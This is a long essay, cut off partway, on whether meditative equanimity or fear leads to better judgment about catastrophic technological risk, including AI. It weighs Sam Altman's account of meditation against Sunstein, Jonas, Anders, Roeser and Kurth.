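# Does emotional equanimity help or hurt judgment about catastrophic technological risk?

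## Fear, worry, equanimity and the problem of rare catastrophes

Equanimity is an even state of mind towards pleasant and unpleasant experience, without suppressing either. Buddhist teachers have cultivated it for more than two thousand years, and psychologists now study it as one result of meditation. Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology will cause harm on a very large scale, such as a reactor meltdown, an engineered virus that escapes, or an AI system that its developers cannot control. A fairly small group of engineers, executives and officials usually judges such risks. They may be frightened, calm by temperament, or calm through practice.

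Whether practised calm improves or worsens judgment about catastrophic technological risk is an open question, and general findings about emotion do not settle it. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that emotions drive decisions powerfully and predictably, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse.

### Affect, fear and worry

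Affect is the feeling that something is good or bad, whether or not the person notices it. It can be as slight as the unease someone feels on reading the word "asbestos" in a surveyor's report. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) distinguish "risk as feelings", the fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and scientific deliberation. People who rely on the first are using the affect heuristic, which means they judge how risky or beneficial a thing is by how they feel about it.

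Fear is stronger and more specific than affect. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* builds on work by the psychologists Lerner and Keltner, who found that fear and anger have opposite effects on risky choices, although both are unpleasant and intense. Frightened people see the situation as uncertain and largely outside their control, and take fewer risks, while angry people feel certain and in control, and take more. If that is right, the effect of calming down on risk-taking depends on which emotion the person was feeling.

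Fear is also a feeling a person has now about something that may happen later. In *Risk as feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues call fear, anxiety and dread anticipatory emotions, and distinguish them from anticipated emotions, which a person expects to feel in the future. An engineer who is calm now can still consider how terrible she would feel after an accident. The paper's main claim is that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from their considered assessment of it, and that when they do, the emotion often drives behaviour.

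Worry is repeated, usually unpleasant thinking about a possible bad outcome, whereas fear is more of a bodily reaction. Researchers measure worry by asking people how often and how strongly they worry. In the survey behind *Functional and dysfunctional fear of COVID-19*, 34% of respondents said they had not worried about catching the disease in the past three weeks. Among those who had worried, 35% had done so once or twice and 21% more than ten times. The researchers asked separately how likely and how severe people thought infection would be, and how much control they thought they had. They were right to separate these questions, because a person can rarely worry about a disaster they think is fairly likely, or often worry about one they think is extremely unlikely.

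Emotions can also be divided into integral ones, which come from the matter being decided, and incidental ones, which carry over from something unrelated. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* gives the example of a patient who is afraid because of a diagnosis and still angry about a quarrel with a spouse. The fear is integral to the choice of treatment, while the anger is incidental. The anger is irrelevant to which treatment is best but can still affect the choice, especially if the patient is bad with numbers.

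Practised calm straddles this line. The pleasant calm that follows a morning's meditation is incidental to whatever the meditator has to judge later that day, and if it makes a reactor seem safer, it misleads in the same way as the patient's anger. But meditators also aim to change how they respond to whatever comes up, including fear caused by the reactor itself. Psychologists use "equanimity" to mean this second effect.

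### What equanimity is

Most researchers now use the definition of equanimity from *Moving Beyond Mindfulness* (Desbordes, Gard and colleagues, 2015). Equanimity here means evenness of mind toward any experience or object, whatever its origin and whether it is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. It can be a passing state or a lasting tendency. Desbordes and colleagues wanted a separate word because "mindfulness" had come to cover several different things, some of which they thought were better described as equanimity. They proposed that studies of meditation should measure equanimity as an outcome in its own right.

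Mindfulness is attention to present experience without judging it, and the word also covers the exercises that train this attention. *Relating Equanimity to Mindfulness* (Anālayo, 2021) quotes a clarification by Jon Kabat-Zinn, whose definition of mindfulness is the standard one, that judgments still arise but the meditator does not have to react to each of them. A mindful inspector can therefore still conclude that a plant is unsafe. According to *Development and Validation of the Equanimity Scale-16* (Rogers, Shires and Cayoun, 2020), mindfulness makes a person aware of an experience, and equanimity lets them look at it evenly, without resisting it or clinging to it.

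A person with equanimity in this sense can still feel fear, and the initial alarm may be as sharp as anybody else's. Desbordes and colleagues say the main "signature" of equanimity is that the person disengages sooner from the first emotional response and returns faster to baseline. Much of the later argument depends on this difference in duration, because a person with equanimity keeps the benefit of fear if it comes from the initial alarm, but could lose it if fear helps by persisting until somebody deals with the problem.

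*The Decoupling Model of Equanimity* (Hadash, Segev and colleagues, 2016) gives a more exact account. People ordinarily want pleasant experiences and do not want unpleasant ones. On this model, equanimity weakens the link between wanting and pleasantness, so that what a person wants no longer follows automatically from how an experience feels or is expected to feel. It depends more on their values and long-term goals. A manager with equanimity in this sense would find a bad safety report as unpleasant as anyone else would, but would still read all of it.

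Buddhist sources favour equanimity less uniformly than its modern reputation suggests. Anālayo distinguishes three kinds: a neutral feeling; impartiality towards other people; and equipoise, or mental balance whatever happens. The third is closest to what psychologists study. Early texts teach that the first is sometimes worth cultivating and sometimes not, depending on whether it leads to harm. In a story about the second, the Buddha's attendant Ānanda looks on while another monk repeatedly and wrongly contradicts a respected elder in public. The Buddha rebukes Ānanda for his equanimity, because compassion required him to step in.

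### How psychologists measure it

Researchers mostly measure equanimity with questionnaires. Rogers and colleagues collected 517 items from twenty existing questionnaires, cut them to 42, gave these to 223 adults and kept the 16 that worked best. The answers fell into two groups, which they named experiential acceptance and non-reactivity. A person can have one without the other. Someone who is grieving, for example, may react strongly and fully accept that reaction. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between two sittings two to six weeks apart, though only 73 people took part in both.

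Juneau, Pellerin and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and validity of an equanimity questionnaire*, built a different scale and tested it on 265 adults in France. Half of it measures an "even-minded state of mind", with items such as remaining serene whatever happens. The other half measures "hedonic independence", or not getting carried away by pleasant things. The two halves correlated at only 0.17, so people who stay steady under stress are only slightly more likely than others to stay steady around something they want, and a technologist who is calm about the chance of an accident could still be carried away by excitement about a launch.

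In that study, even-mindedness had a correlation of −0.74 with neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to negative emotion. The two measures therefore share about 55% of their variation (the square of the correlation). A person can score well on the scale simply by having been born placid, and few of the participants meditated at all (18% in one half of the sample and 11% in the other). Anālayo cites another study by Juneau's group in which people with more experience of mindfulness practice had higher equanimity scores. That could mean that practice produces equanimity, or that calm people keep meditating and restless ones give up.

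Following the same people through a course of training gets closer to an answer. In *Examining the Decoupling Model of Equanimity in Mindfulness Training*, Shoham and colleagues (2018) gave 82 adults who had never meditated six training sessions over three weeks. They collected 52 short reports from each, two or three a day, before and during the course. Other researchers have tried to measure equanimity without asking people about it. *Self-Reported Trait Mindfulness and Affective Reactivity* suggests using skin conductance and heart rate variability. *The Effects of Dose, Practice Habits, and Objects of Focus*, an analysis of 280,000 sessions on a meditation app, measures equanimity by how steady a user's mood ratings are over five sessions. This is a rough proxy, because someone who is miserable every day also has steady mood ratings.

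These instruments measure how calm a person is, not how well they judge danger, so any evidence linking the two has to come from other research.

### What equanimity is not

Suppose an engineer in a meeting reads that a safety valve has cracked. She feels sudden alarm but keeps a straight face and carries on. This is suppression, which Gross (2002) defines as inhibiting the outward signs of an inner feeling. It begins only once the emotion is under way, and she still feels the alarm. Juneau and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.05) between suppression and even-mindedness.

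Or she might tell herself that the backup valve will hold. This is reappraisal, which means changing a feeling by thinking differently about what caused it. According to Gross, it happens before the emotion has fully formed. Reappraisal overlaps somewhat with equanimity, with a correlation of 0.29 between even-mindedness and positive reappraisal in the French sample. But the difference matters a lot for estimating risk, because reappraisal calms the engineer by changing what she believes about the facts. This corrects an excessive fear if the backup valve is sound, but if it isn't, she has talked herself into a mistake. With equanimity, she would let her alarm rise and fade without changing her view of the valve.

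Indifference is hard to tell from equanimity, at least from outside, but an indifferent engineer no longer cares whether a valve breaks. Buddhist writers call indifference a "near enemy" of equanimity, a state that people easily mistake for it. An article in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle lists indifference, detachment, apathy and passivity as the most significant near enemies. But Rogers and colleagues are willing to call equanimity a kind of detachment, provided the word means freedom from craving and aversion and the person still pays attention and cares.

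Optimism is an expectation about how things will turn out, which equanimity doesn't require. A person can believe that disaster is likely and still be calm about it. The questionnaires mix the two slightly. For example, a calm pessimist would score lower on the French scale's item about whether people feel that their problems are temporary and have solutions.

### Why rare catastrophes teach so little

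People get better at most kinds of judgment through feedback. A weather forecaster, for example, learns within a day whether it rained. Tail risks, which are unlikely outcomes that would cause very large harm, give almost no such feedback.

A familiar example is the "1-in-100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. If that chance stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the probability of going thirty years without such a flood is 0.99^30, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* gives homeowners the same figure for a 30-year mortgage, and *Flood Maps*, from the US agency FEMA, gives at least one in four.

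So someone who lives with a danger of this size for a thirty-year career has about a three-in-four chance of never seeing the catastrophe happen. In that case, a person who thought there was no danger never learns of the mistake, while a person who correctly put the risk at 1% a year has no event to point to and looks like a worrier by retirement.

Years without a disaster provide some evidence about the risk, but surprisingly little. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a plant's yearly chance of disaster is 1% or 0.1%. The probability of thirty years without a disaster is 0.74 at the 1% rate and 0.97 at the 0.1% rate. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, thirty such years should lower her confidence in the 1% figure from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.97), or about 43%. She would need about 330 years without a disaster to reach odds of twenty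 to one in favour of the 0.1% figure.

For floods, planners can get around this problem by comparing many towns. Among a thousand similar towns on separate rivers, about ten will have such a flood in an average year, and planners elsewhere can learn from them. A new technology may have no comparable cases, and the very worst outcomes might leave nobody to learn from them. We can therefore seldom tell from experience whether a director's calm is well founded or merely complacent, because either kind of director will probably retire without having had a catastrophe.

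### Four tasks of judgment

"Good judgment" about a danger covers at least four tasks, and calm could help with one while it hurts another.

1. Estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
2. Noticing signs that something is going wrong. This takes vigilance, which is sustained attention to signs of danger and may or may not come with fear.
3. Choosing what to do, given the estimate. A person's attitude to gains and losses enters here, including loss aversion, the habit of giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.
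4. Acting on the choice, and continuing to act when it is expensive or unpopular.

These correspond quite closely to four functions of affect in *The functions of affect in health communications*, a paper about decisions on cancer screening and treatment. Affect can serve as information (how bad does this feel?), as a spotlight that directs attention, as a common currency for comparing unlike things, and as a motivator. If feelings serve all four functions, a change in feeling could help with one and hurt another. An official might estimate a danger better because they are calm, and then never act on it.

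People hold three main positions on this question. The first is that good judgment about catastrophe requires calm, because fear distorts thinking. The second is that it requires fear, because without fear people do not take a remote disaster seriously enough to prevent it. The third is that neither is right in itself, and people should feel as much fear as the facts warrant.

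## The case that calm is needed

People who think good judgment requires calm usually begin with the effects of panic. Panicky people change plans too often, lose track of how likely things are and alarm the people around them, all of which is undesirable in someone who controls a dangerous technology.

### Sam Altman's account of becoming calm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered himself as an example in *Leading with Crippling Anxiety, Discovering Meditation, and Building Intelligence with Self-Awareness*, an Art of Accomplishment podcast interview from January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said he had started his career as "a very anxious, high-strung person". He would come to work every day in some sort of panic, convinced that everything he had thought the day before was bad and that the company had to change strategy at once.

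He remembered a weekend about fifteen years earlier when he was negotiating an important deal against a deadline. It was about 95°F (35°C) in his house, and he lay on the floor trying to breathe. Looking back, he thought the stress hadn't given him better ideas or reassured the other side, and had only made the deal less likely.

Altman used to dismiss meditation as a waste of time and took it up only years after that weekend. He began with guided exercises and moved on to sitting for an hour with his eyes closed, not trying to do anything. He thinks meditation probably helped him more than anything else he tried. He said the steadiness it brought leads to "much better answers on much harder problems", and that almost every situation benefits from calm. By 2022 he was meditating less, mostly for enjoyment. According to Salon's *Zen and the artificial intelligence*, he had also practised for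 years with Jack Kornfield, a well-known American teacher of Buddhist meditation.

Applying the lesson to AI, he said that some of the communities most involved in AI safety were "the people that are the least calm", and that it would be "quite bad" if they built AI and were responsible for its safety. He thought he could bring a calmer temperament. He also recalled a line from the short story "The Gentle Seduction", which he admitted he was misquoting: only people who knew caution without fear made it through. He said that people who decide humanity's future out of deep fear and panic are likely to make some very bad choices.

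Altman sees some use in fear. When the hosts asked if he would press a button that let an AI experience fear, he said "Of course", because fear often carries an important signal and helps creatures learn and stay alive. He also thought that the "very non calm people" at OpenAI were effective and probably a good complement to the rest. He thinks people can be calm without believing that AI is safe. In 2023 he told an audience that people should be "somewhat scared", Salon reported. By September 2026 he was saying that the world is right to be afraid (Constantin, 2026, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*).

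Other remarks in the interview are harder to reconcile with caution. Altman said that meditation had left him with a sense "that none of this really matters that much", and that he trusts it "will all somehow eventually work out". The feeling that little matters could be healthy detachment or the indifference that Buddhists call equanimity's near enemy. Altman says he still cares a great deal and that meditation made him care more about his work, but an outsider can't check this from an interview. His trust that things will work out is a forecast, and meditating can't show him whether a technology is safe.

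Altman's calm may also go further than equanimity as psychologists define it, since equanimity leaves the first alarm intact. He said that he does not suppress anger or pretend to be calm, which fits that definition. But he also said that in meditation the difficult material eventually "stops showing up or at least shows up much less", and that he gets angry less often than he used to. He didn't say whether the same is true of his fear, but if it is, he may be losing some of the signal he says is important.

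The interview is weak evidence that meditation improves decisions. It is one man's memory of his own improvement over years in which he also negotiated many more deals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from meditation and how much from experience. He even said that seeing things work out repeatedly over a career is the best way to learn detachment.

### Fear and the demand for protection

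The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends calm in public decisions, where frightened voters are a greater worry than frightened executives. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that people feeling intense emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. He draws on experiments in which the probability of a frightening outcome had surprisingly little effect on how much people would pay to avoid it.

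Sunstein is mainly interested in how public fear affects law. Frightened people demand protection, and elected officials have strong incentives to provide it even when the danger is tiny. One of his examples is the American "summer of the shark" in 2001. A news search found 940 references to shark attacks in one month, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. People called for new regulations and eventually got them.

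Sunstein wants to put some distance between public alarm and the final decision. He would have legislatures delegate more to specialists in the executive branch, who would compare the costs and benefits of each measure, which requires estimating how likely the harm is. He thinks American courts already push agencies in this direction, if rather haphazardly. The Supreme Court required the federal workplace-safety agency to show that a risk was significant before regulating it, and suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not qualify but that one in a thousand might. Another court threw out a ban on asbestos products. By the environmental agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43–76 million for each life saved.

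Sunstein doesn't think officials should ignore fear, even when it is baseless. Fear is unpleasant in itself and can do further damage, for instance by keeping people off aeroplanes. If information fails to reassure the public but a cheap measure would, he thinks the government should take it.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object to giving politically insulated officials this much authority in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They think people's cultural values shape what they fear, so an official who tries to correct the public's mistakes may end up overruling its values. Sunstein accepts that specialists can be wrong and that a democracy may override them when its values justify it, but he thinks most disagreement between experts and the public about things like sharks is about facts.

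I would be a mistake to carry the shark example straight over to a new technology, since anyone can count shark attacks.

Often nobody can say how likely a new technology is to cause a catastrophe. Sunstein concedes in his footnotes that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case, and that it may be worth spending money to prevent even a very unlikely large-scale catastrophe, such as biological terrorism.

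Sunstein takes this further in a later paper, *‘We simply do not know’*, which is about Knightian uncertainty. In such cases, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from ordinary risk, people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. One rule for these cases is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A gets you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You might reasonably pick A if you knew that the bullet was extremely unlikely, but B looks a lot better if you have no idea how likely it is.

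Sunstein recommends maximin only in some cases. Eliminating every worst case from AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth, and a society that applied the rule to every hazard could ruin itself. The rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and caution doesn't require giving up too much. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a catastrophe are unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. His *Laws of Fear* likewise keeps a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks.

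Sunstein argues against substituting fear for an estimate of the risk, but his argument doesn't imply that the estimate will be reassuring. A calm official who followed his reasoning could end up demanding much the same protection as a frightened citizen.

Sunstein also worries about people who aren't frightened enough. They often treat a small risk as if it were zero. That may be sensible for one person, but it is a mistake for a government, because if 200 million people each face a risk of one in 500,000, about 400 of them will come to harm. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests using vivid reminders of disaster to get people to protect themselves, so he is willing to use emotion when people neglect a risk.

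### Dread as a compulsion

Some people who were once terrified of AI argue that dread of it works like an addiction. A pounding heart and quick breathing prepare a person to fight or run from a threat within minutes. Nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by running, so in their view, a person whose heart pounds at the thought of one is not responding accurately to their surroundings.

On this account, the dread comes from some older pain that has nothing to do with AI. Thinking obsessively about AI strategy distracts from the pain without relieving it, much as drink does for an alcoholic, so the person has to keep doing it. They may feel they are looking for the truth, but their thinking also serves to keep the fear going. The advice is to break this habit first by noticing the thoughts, returning attention to the body and feeling the terror in small doses. The person can do something useful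 about AI only after that, and anything they do before then will probably make matters worse.

People who hold this view can believe without contradiction that AI is dangerous, and some do. They claim that fear makes it harder for people to see the danger clearly or work out what to do about it.

The case for calm seems partly right. Some people describe years of rumination about AI that felt like work but achieved nothing, and say they made progress only after they stopped. But the stronger claim, that calm is necessary, has several problems.

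A danger can be urgent even when it isn't a matter of minutes. Suppose someone is locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days, and the door has a five-digit combination lock. At one second per attempt, trying all 100,000 combinations takes nearly 28 hours. No particular minute is decisive, but the prisoner needs to start soon. A defender of calm can reply that the prisoner needs to work steadily and that a racing heart will only cause mistakes. That is a fair point about panic, but a defender who makes it concedes that someone can feel urgency about a slower danger without being deluded.

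The insistence that people resolve their fears first is also too strong. People with many unresolved fears have done a great deal of valuable work, and working on one's own fears can take over a life just as worrying about AI can. Some people say they feel no dread and still think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, so dread can't fully explain the belief.

Another problem with the diagnosis is that it is hard to dispute. It could apply to anything people care about strongly, and if objecting to it counts as a symptom, no objection can count against it. It would be better to test it, for example by giving the same research problem to people who feel dread and people who have calmed down, and comparing their progress.

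### Alarm as a contagion

Other critics think alarm about AI spreads from person to person. This is plausible, especially online, where frightened people have more reason to post about AI than calm people do. Readers therefore overestimate how common the fear is and become more frightened themselves.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He argues that companies and commentators have learned that frightening stories attract attention, and that exaggerated fear then produces bad policy. He places fear of AI in a long series of panics that proved wrong, including predictions of mass famine in the 1960s and claims in the 1970s that the earth could not sustain four billion people.

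*AI and the falling sky*, an article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, makes a similar point with a Buddhist tale. A fruit falls on the head of a hare lying under a palm tree. The hare decides that the earth is ending and runs, and soon deer, buffalo, tigers and elephants are stampeding behind it. Sharp (2026) is milder in *Some of All Fears*, where he calls anxiety about AI rational but describes the public conversation in the days before he wrote as "absurd and irresponsible".

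None of this shows that the danger is unreal. People can catch a true belief from one another as easily as a false one, and a person can fear AI because of some childhood misery and still be right about AI. But if alarm is contagious, other people's alarm is weaker evidence of danger. The worry of a thousand people counts for a good deal if each examined the arguments separately, but if nearly all of them caught it from a few others, it counts for little more than the worry of those few. Either way, the next step is to look at the arguments. In the traditional ending of the hare's story, a lion stops the stampede by asking who saw the earth break up, then goes back to the tree to look.

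Calm can be explained away in the same manner. People also reassure one another, and some who loudly dismiss AI risk may do so because they find the thought of extinction unbearable. If this explanation discredited their view, the critics' explanation would discredit alarm too, and we would be left with no views at all.

Lewis's list of false alarms is better evidence than his psychological claims, since it suggests that predictions of doom are often wrong. But he selected the failures, and they include a 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. He answers that Covid-19 killed seven million over three years. The forecast was too high, but a deadly pandemic did follow. Also, no such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be around to add it.

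### What survived crises can teach

That limit also applies to Altman's argument. He says he learned from experience that crises that look as if they will end a company usually don't, and that "even if they do, you get to go start another thing."

Suppose a founder starts ten ventures, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, so the founder can safely trust that at least one will succeed and has little reason to agonise over each setback.

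Now suppose a technology goes through ten generations, each with an independent 10% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The odds at each step are the same as the founder's, but here a single failure would lose everything and leave no chance to start again.

We can't learn much about the chance of an unrecoverable crisis from surviving recoverable ones. Even thirty years without a disaster at a plant is fairly weak evidence that the plant is safe, and a history of difficult deals and funding rounds isn't evidence about the plant at all. *‘We simply do not know’* quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes on the habit of assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than experience justifies. Sunstein's example is a person who reasons that because new technologies have not done horrific harm in the past, AI won't either.

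Companies also differ from technologies in that a founder's confidence can help keep a company alive. One of the interviewers remarked that the more he believed a crisis would end his company, the more likely it became to do so, and Altman agreed there was something in this. It makes sense, because employees and investors watch the founder and may leave if he looks defeated. But confidence won't stop an engineered virus from escaping, and might make people less careful in handling it.

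Altman evidently takes some bad outcomes seriously. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quotes him on two ways AI progress could go very badly "and that we must avoid". The objection is only that his reason for trusting that things work out doesn't apply to outcomes like these.

His defenders reply that panic doesn't help with either recoverable or unrecoverable dangers. A panicked leader who changes strategy every morning will handle an unrecoverable danger at least as badly as a recoverable one, and won't get a second attempt. If anything, clear thinking matters more when a mistake is permanent. I think this reply is sound as far as it goes.

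 What Altman learned about panic carries over to catastrophic risk, even though what he learned about outcomes doesn't.

But Altman compares panic with calm, and most fear is not panic. An engineer might worry about a cracked valve for a month, yet still sleep reasonably well, leave the company's strategy alone, and keep asking until somebody replaces the valve. Nothing in his experience suggests she would do better without the worry.

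## The case that fear is needed

If the engineer had stopped worrying about the cracked valve after the first meeting, it might not have been fixed. Cases like hers suggest the second position, that good judgment about catastrophe requires fear.

### Jonas and Anders on learning to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known version of this argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). He thought fear could help people discover what they owe to the future, and he called this the "heuristics of fear". Earlier moral philosophers had mostly treated fear as hampering the mind, according to *Methodological and Ontological Foundations of Fear Heuristics in H. Jonas’s Ethics* (2020). Jonas wanted people to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", a phrase quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works*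 (2004). Many scholars think Jonas's book laid the foundations of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harms before anyone has proved them.

Jonas starts by observing that people notice what they value mainly when they might lose it. Few of us think much about our health until we fall ill. With a powerful new technology, though, waiting for the loss could be fatal, and there may be no past disaster to learn from. So Jonas thinks people have a duty to imagine the disaster in advance, and a second duty to let what they imagine affect them. A charging animal frightens people automatically, but the fate of people two hundred years from now doesn't, so he recommends practising this kind of fear deliberately, much as a meditation teacher recommends practising calm.

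Jonas concludes that when forecasts about a very powerful technology conflict, decision-makers should give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss. One reason is that modern technology makes large changes quickly, whereas evolution moves in small steps and can survive its mistakes. Technologies also gather momentum, which leaves later generations less free to reverse them. And anyone who gambles with all of humanity is gambling with other people's lives. Jonas thought a leader might take such a gamble to escape an even worse disaster, but never just to make a good life better.

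A calm official could follow that rule, since it is close to maximin. Jonas needs fear for the earlier steps, where people notice what they could lose and start to care about it. Even then, imagining a disaster can show people what it would destroy but not how likely it is, because they can picture a far-fetched disaster as vividly as a likely one.

Jonas also answered people who mock failed predictions. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*, and he thought it would be very unjust to deride the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out fairly well. If a town strengthens its dam after a warning and the dam holds, the warning may look like a false alarm even though it worked. Some of the failures on lists like James Lewis's could be of this kind. But this defense applies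 only if somebody acted on the warning and the action could plausibly have prevented the harm. If the town did nothing and the dam held anyway, that counts somewhat against whoever gave the warning.

Günther Anders, another German philosopher, anticipated much of this, as Grelz points out in the journal Existenz. Anders's main idea, in writing about nuclear weapons, was that people can make far more than they can imagine or feel. He called this mismatch the "Promethean gap", which *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* describes as including gaps between production and imagination and between doing and feeling. In a 1956 passage quoted by Dawsey (2026), Anders wrote that people can kill hundreds of thousands with bombs but cannot sufficiently mourn them. Later research on numbness to large numbers lends his view some support.

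If Anders is right, much of people's calm about nuclear weapons is a failure of imagination, and people in high office are no less prone to it. He says, in a passage reproduced on the website Aphelis, that the people who control the apocalypse are as incompetent as everybody else, because they can't picture what they are able to build either. This counts against Sunstein's hope that specialists will judge danger better than a frightened public. Sunstein could reply that his specialists only have to estimate the harm, and that someone can count deaths correctly without being able to feel them.

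Anders also prescribed exercises. His *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, from the 1950s, tells readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom", so that they don't begin the day with the illusion of a stable world. Elsewhere he wrote, "Have the courage to be afraid" (quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene*, 2024). He told people to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger warranted, and to frighten their neighbours as well.

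Probably no one could feel fear in proportion to the end of humanity, or do useful work while feeling it. Anders also matches fear to the size of the harm and ignores its likelihood, the mistake Sunstein calls probability neglect.

### Roeser on what feelings reveal about risk

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks emotions help people notice moral features of a risk that calculations leave out. Her paper *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012) begins with research by Slovic and his colleagues. Laypeople's estimates of how many deaths various technologies cause each year were close to the experts' figures, but their ratings of how risky the technologies were differed a lot from the experts' ratings. Experts mostly took "risk" to mean annual deaths, while laypeople also considered whether people had chosen the risk, whether the benefits were fairly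 shared and whether the technology could cause a catastrophe.

Roeser thinks laypeople are right to consider more than the average number of deaths when they judge a risk. A hazard that kills 100 people every year and one that has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 both kill 100 people a year on average. But a society can learn from steady losses, such as road deaths, and gradually reduce them, while a nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun and could harm people for generations.

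As evidence that people need emotions to judge risk, she cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with brain damage that left their IQ intact but took away their emotions. In a gambling experiment, the patients took large risks that other people found unacceptable. This is decent evidence that someone with no emotions would judge risks badly, but much weaker evidence that meditators would, because equanimity doesn't remove the first emotional response.

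Roeser is more cautious about fear than about sympathy or indignation. She calls fear ambiguous, because it can point to a real danger but can also rest on mistaken facts or a phobia, as the fear of flying often does. She thinks fear can also reflect knowledge, and cites research in which nanotechnology scientists worried more than the public about some of the technology's risks. Other feelings could mislead experts, including enthusiasm for their own inventions and anxiety about funding. To counter this, she suggests that they imagine themselves as a technology's potential victims.

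Roeser (2019) accepts that emotions such as fear need science and statistics to avoid probability neglect, but says decisions also need moral emotions to avoid "complexity neglect". One of her examples is a Dutch plan to store captured carbon dioxide at Barendrecht. Experts told worried residents that there was no risk and dismissed their concerns as irrational. Resistance was so strong that officials moved the plan to the thinly populated province of Groningen, where politicians dropped it before any real debate. Roeser thinks the authorities went wrong both times, first by ignoring people's fear and then by giving in to it without discussing what people were afraid of.

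Her argument is a good reason to listen to frightened people, but a weaker reason for the person in charge to be frightened. Someone who notices that a meltdown differs morally from a steady toll of road deaths can explain the difference to a calm official, who can take it into account.

### Kurth on anxiety and uncertainty

In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), the philosopher Charlie Kurth defends anxiety, which he distinguishes from fear. He describes anxiety as an unpleasant response to "problematic uncertainty", meaning a threat or challenge whose potential is unclear. Most catastrophic technological risks fit this description, since nobody knows whether the disaster will happen.

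Kurth (2015), in *Moral Anxiety and Moral Agency*, thinks anxiety is useful because it prompts people to reflect and seek information. In one example, a doctor recommends a nursing home for a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, who once made her child promise never to put her in one. The child's unease leads them to think about what the promise meant, ask a friend for advice and be open to changing their mind. Kurth also cites experiments in which anxious people looked for more information, including information that challenged their own views.

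He also thinks this unease reflects well on a person. Someone who felt nothing when deciding about the nursing home would seem disturbingly detached from the stakes and the uncertainty. Many people would probably react the same way to a laboratory director who felt nothing before switching on a system that might be uncontrollable.

Henry Marsh, a neurosurgeon, is one of Kurth's best examples. Marsh lets his anxiety guide him when deciding whether to cut away more of a tumour and risk damaging healthy brain tissue. "You stop when you start getting more anxious", he says. "That's experience." But Marsh's anxiety is well trained, because he has done more than 400 brain operations and presumably found out fairly soon how most of them went. Nobody has lived through 400 launches of a technology that could cause a catastrophe, so a technologist's unease is much less likely to come at the right moment.

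Another example shows that anxiety may not be enough to make people act. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American who later campaigned against slavery, was working as a clerk when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He felt uneasy but wrote it anyway, "through weakness". His distress did lead him to tell his employer and the buyer that he thought slavery was inconsistent with Christianity, but the sale went ahead.

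Kurth grants that intense anxiety can paralyse people, and that anxiety often harms performance when others are evaluating them. He also says he isn't trying to prove that good moral decisions require anxiety. He thinks anxiety is especially well suited to making people deliberate, which leaves open whether curiosity or humility could lead a calm person to deliberate too.

Another difficulty is that there are too many things to be anxious about. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, imagines a lottery in which your name is on one of 1,000 slips. If someone draws your slip, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting even at those odds, and Fritz thinks it would still be fitting at one in 100,000. But by that standard, cancer, war and economic turmoil also merit anxiety, and a person who felt all of it would have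 a miserable life.

Kurth's partial answer is that anxiety is fitting only when a person has reason to investigate the threat further and reduce their exposure to it. Fritz doubts this condition. If Kurth is right, a laboratory director has better grounds for anxiety about the laboratory's work than a member of the public who can do nothing about it.

### The smoke-detector principle

Fritz's lottery raises the question of which small chances deserve a response. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse offers a way to answer it in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. Smoke detectors often go off when somebody burns toast, and people put up with it because they could die if a detector missed a real fire. Nesse argues that natural selection set bodily defences such as pain, vomiting and panic to work in the same way.

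Suppose an impala hears a noise behind a bush that might be a lion. Let C be the cost of running away and L the loss if there is a lion and the impala stays. Assume for now that running gives complete protection. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Lion | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| Impala runs | C | C (false alarm) |
| Impala stays | L (missed danger) | 0 |

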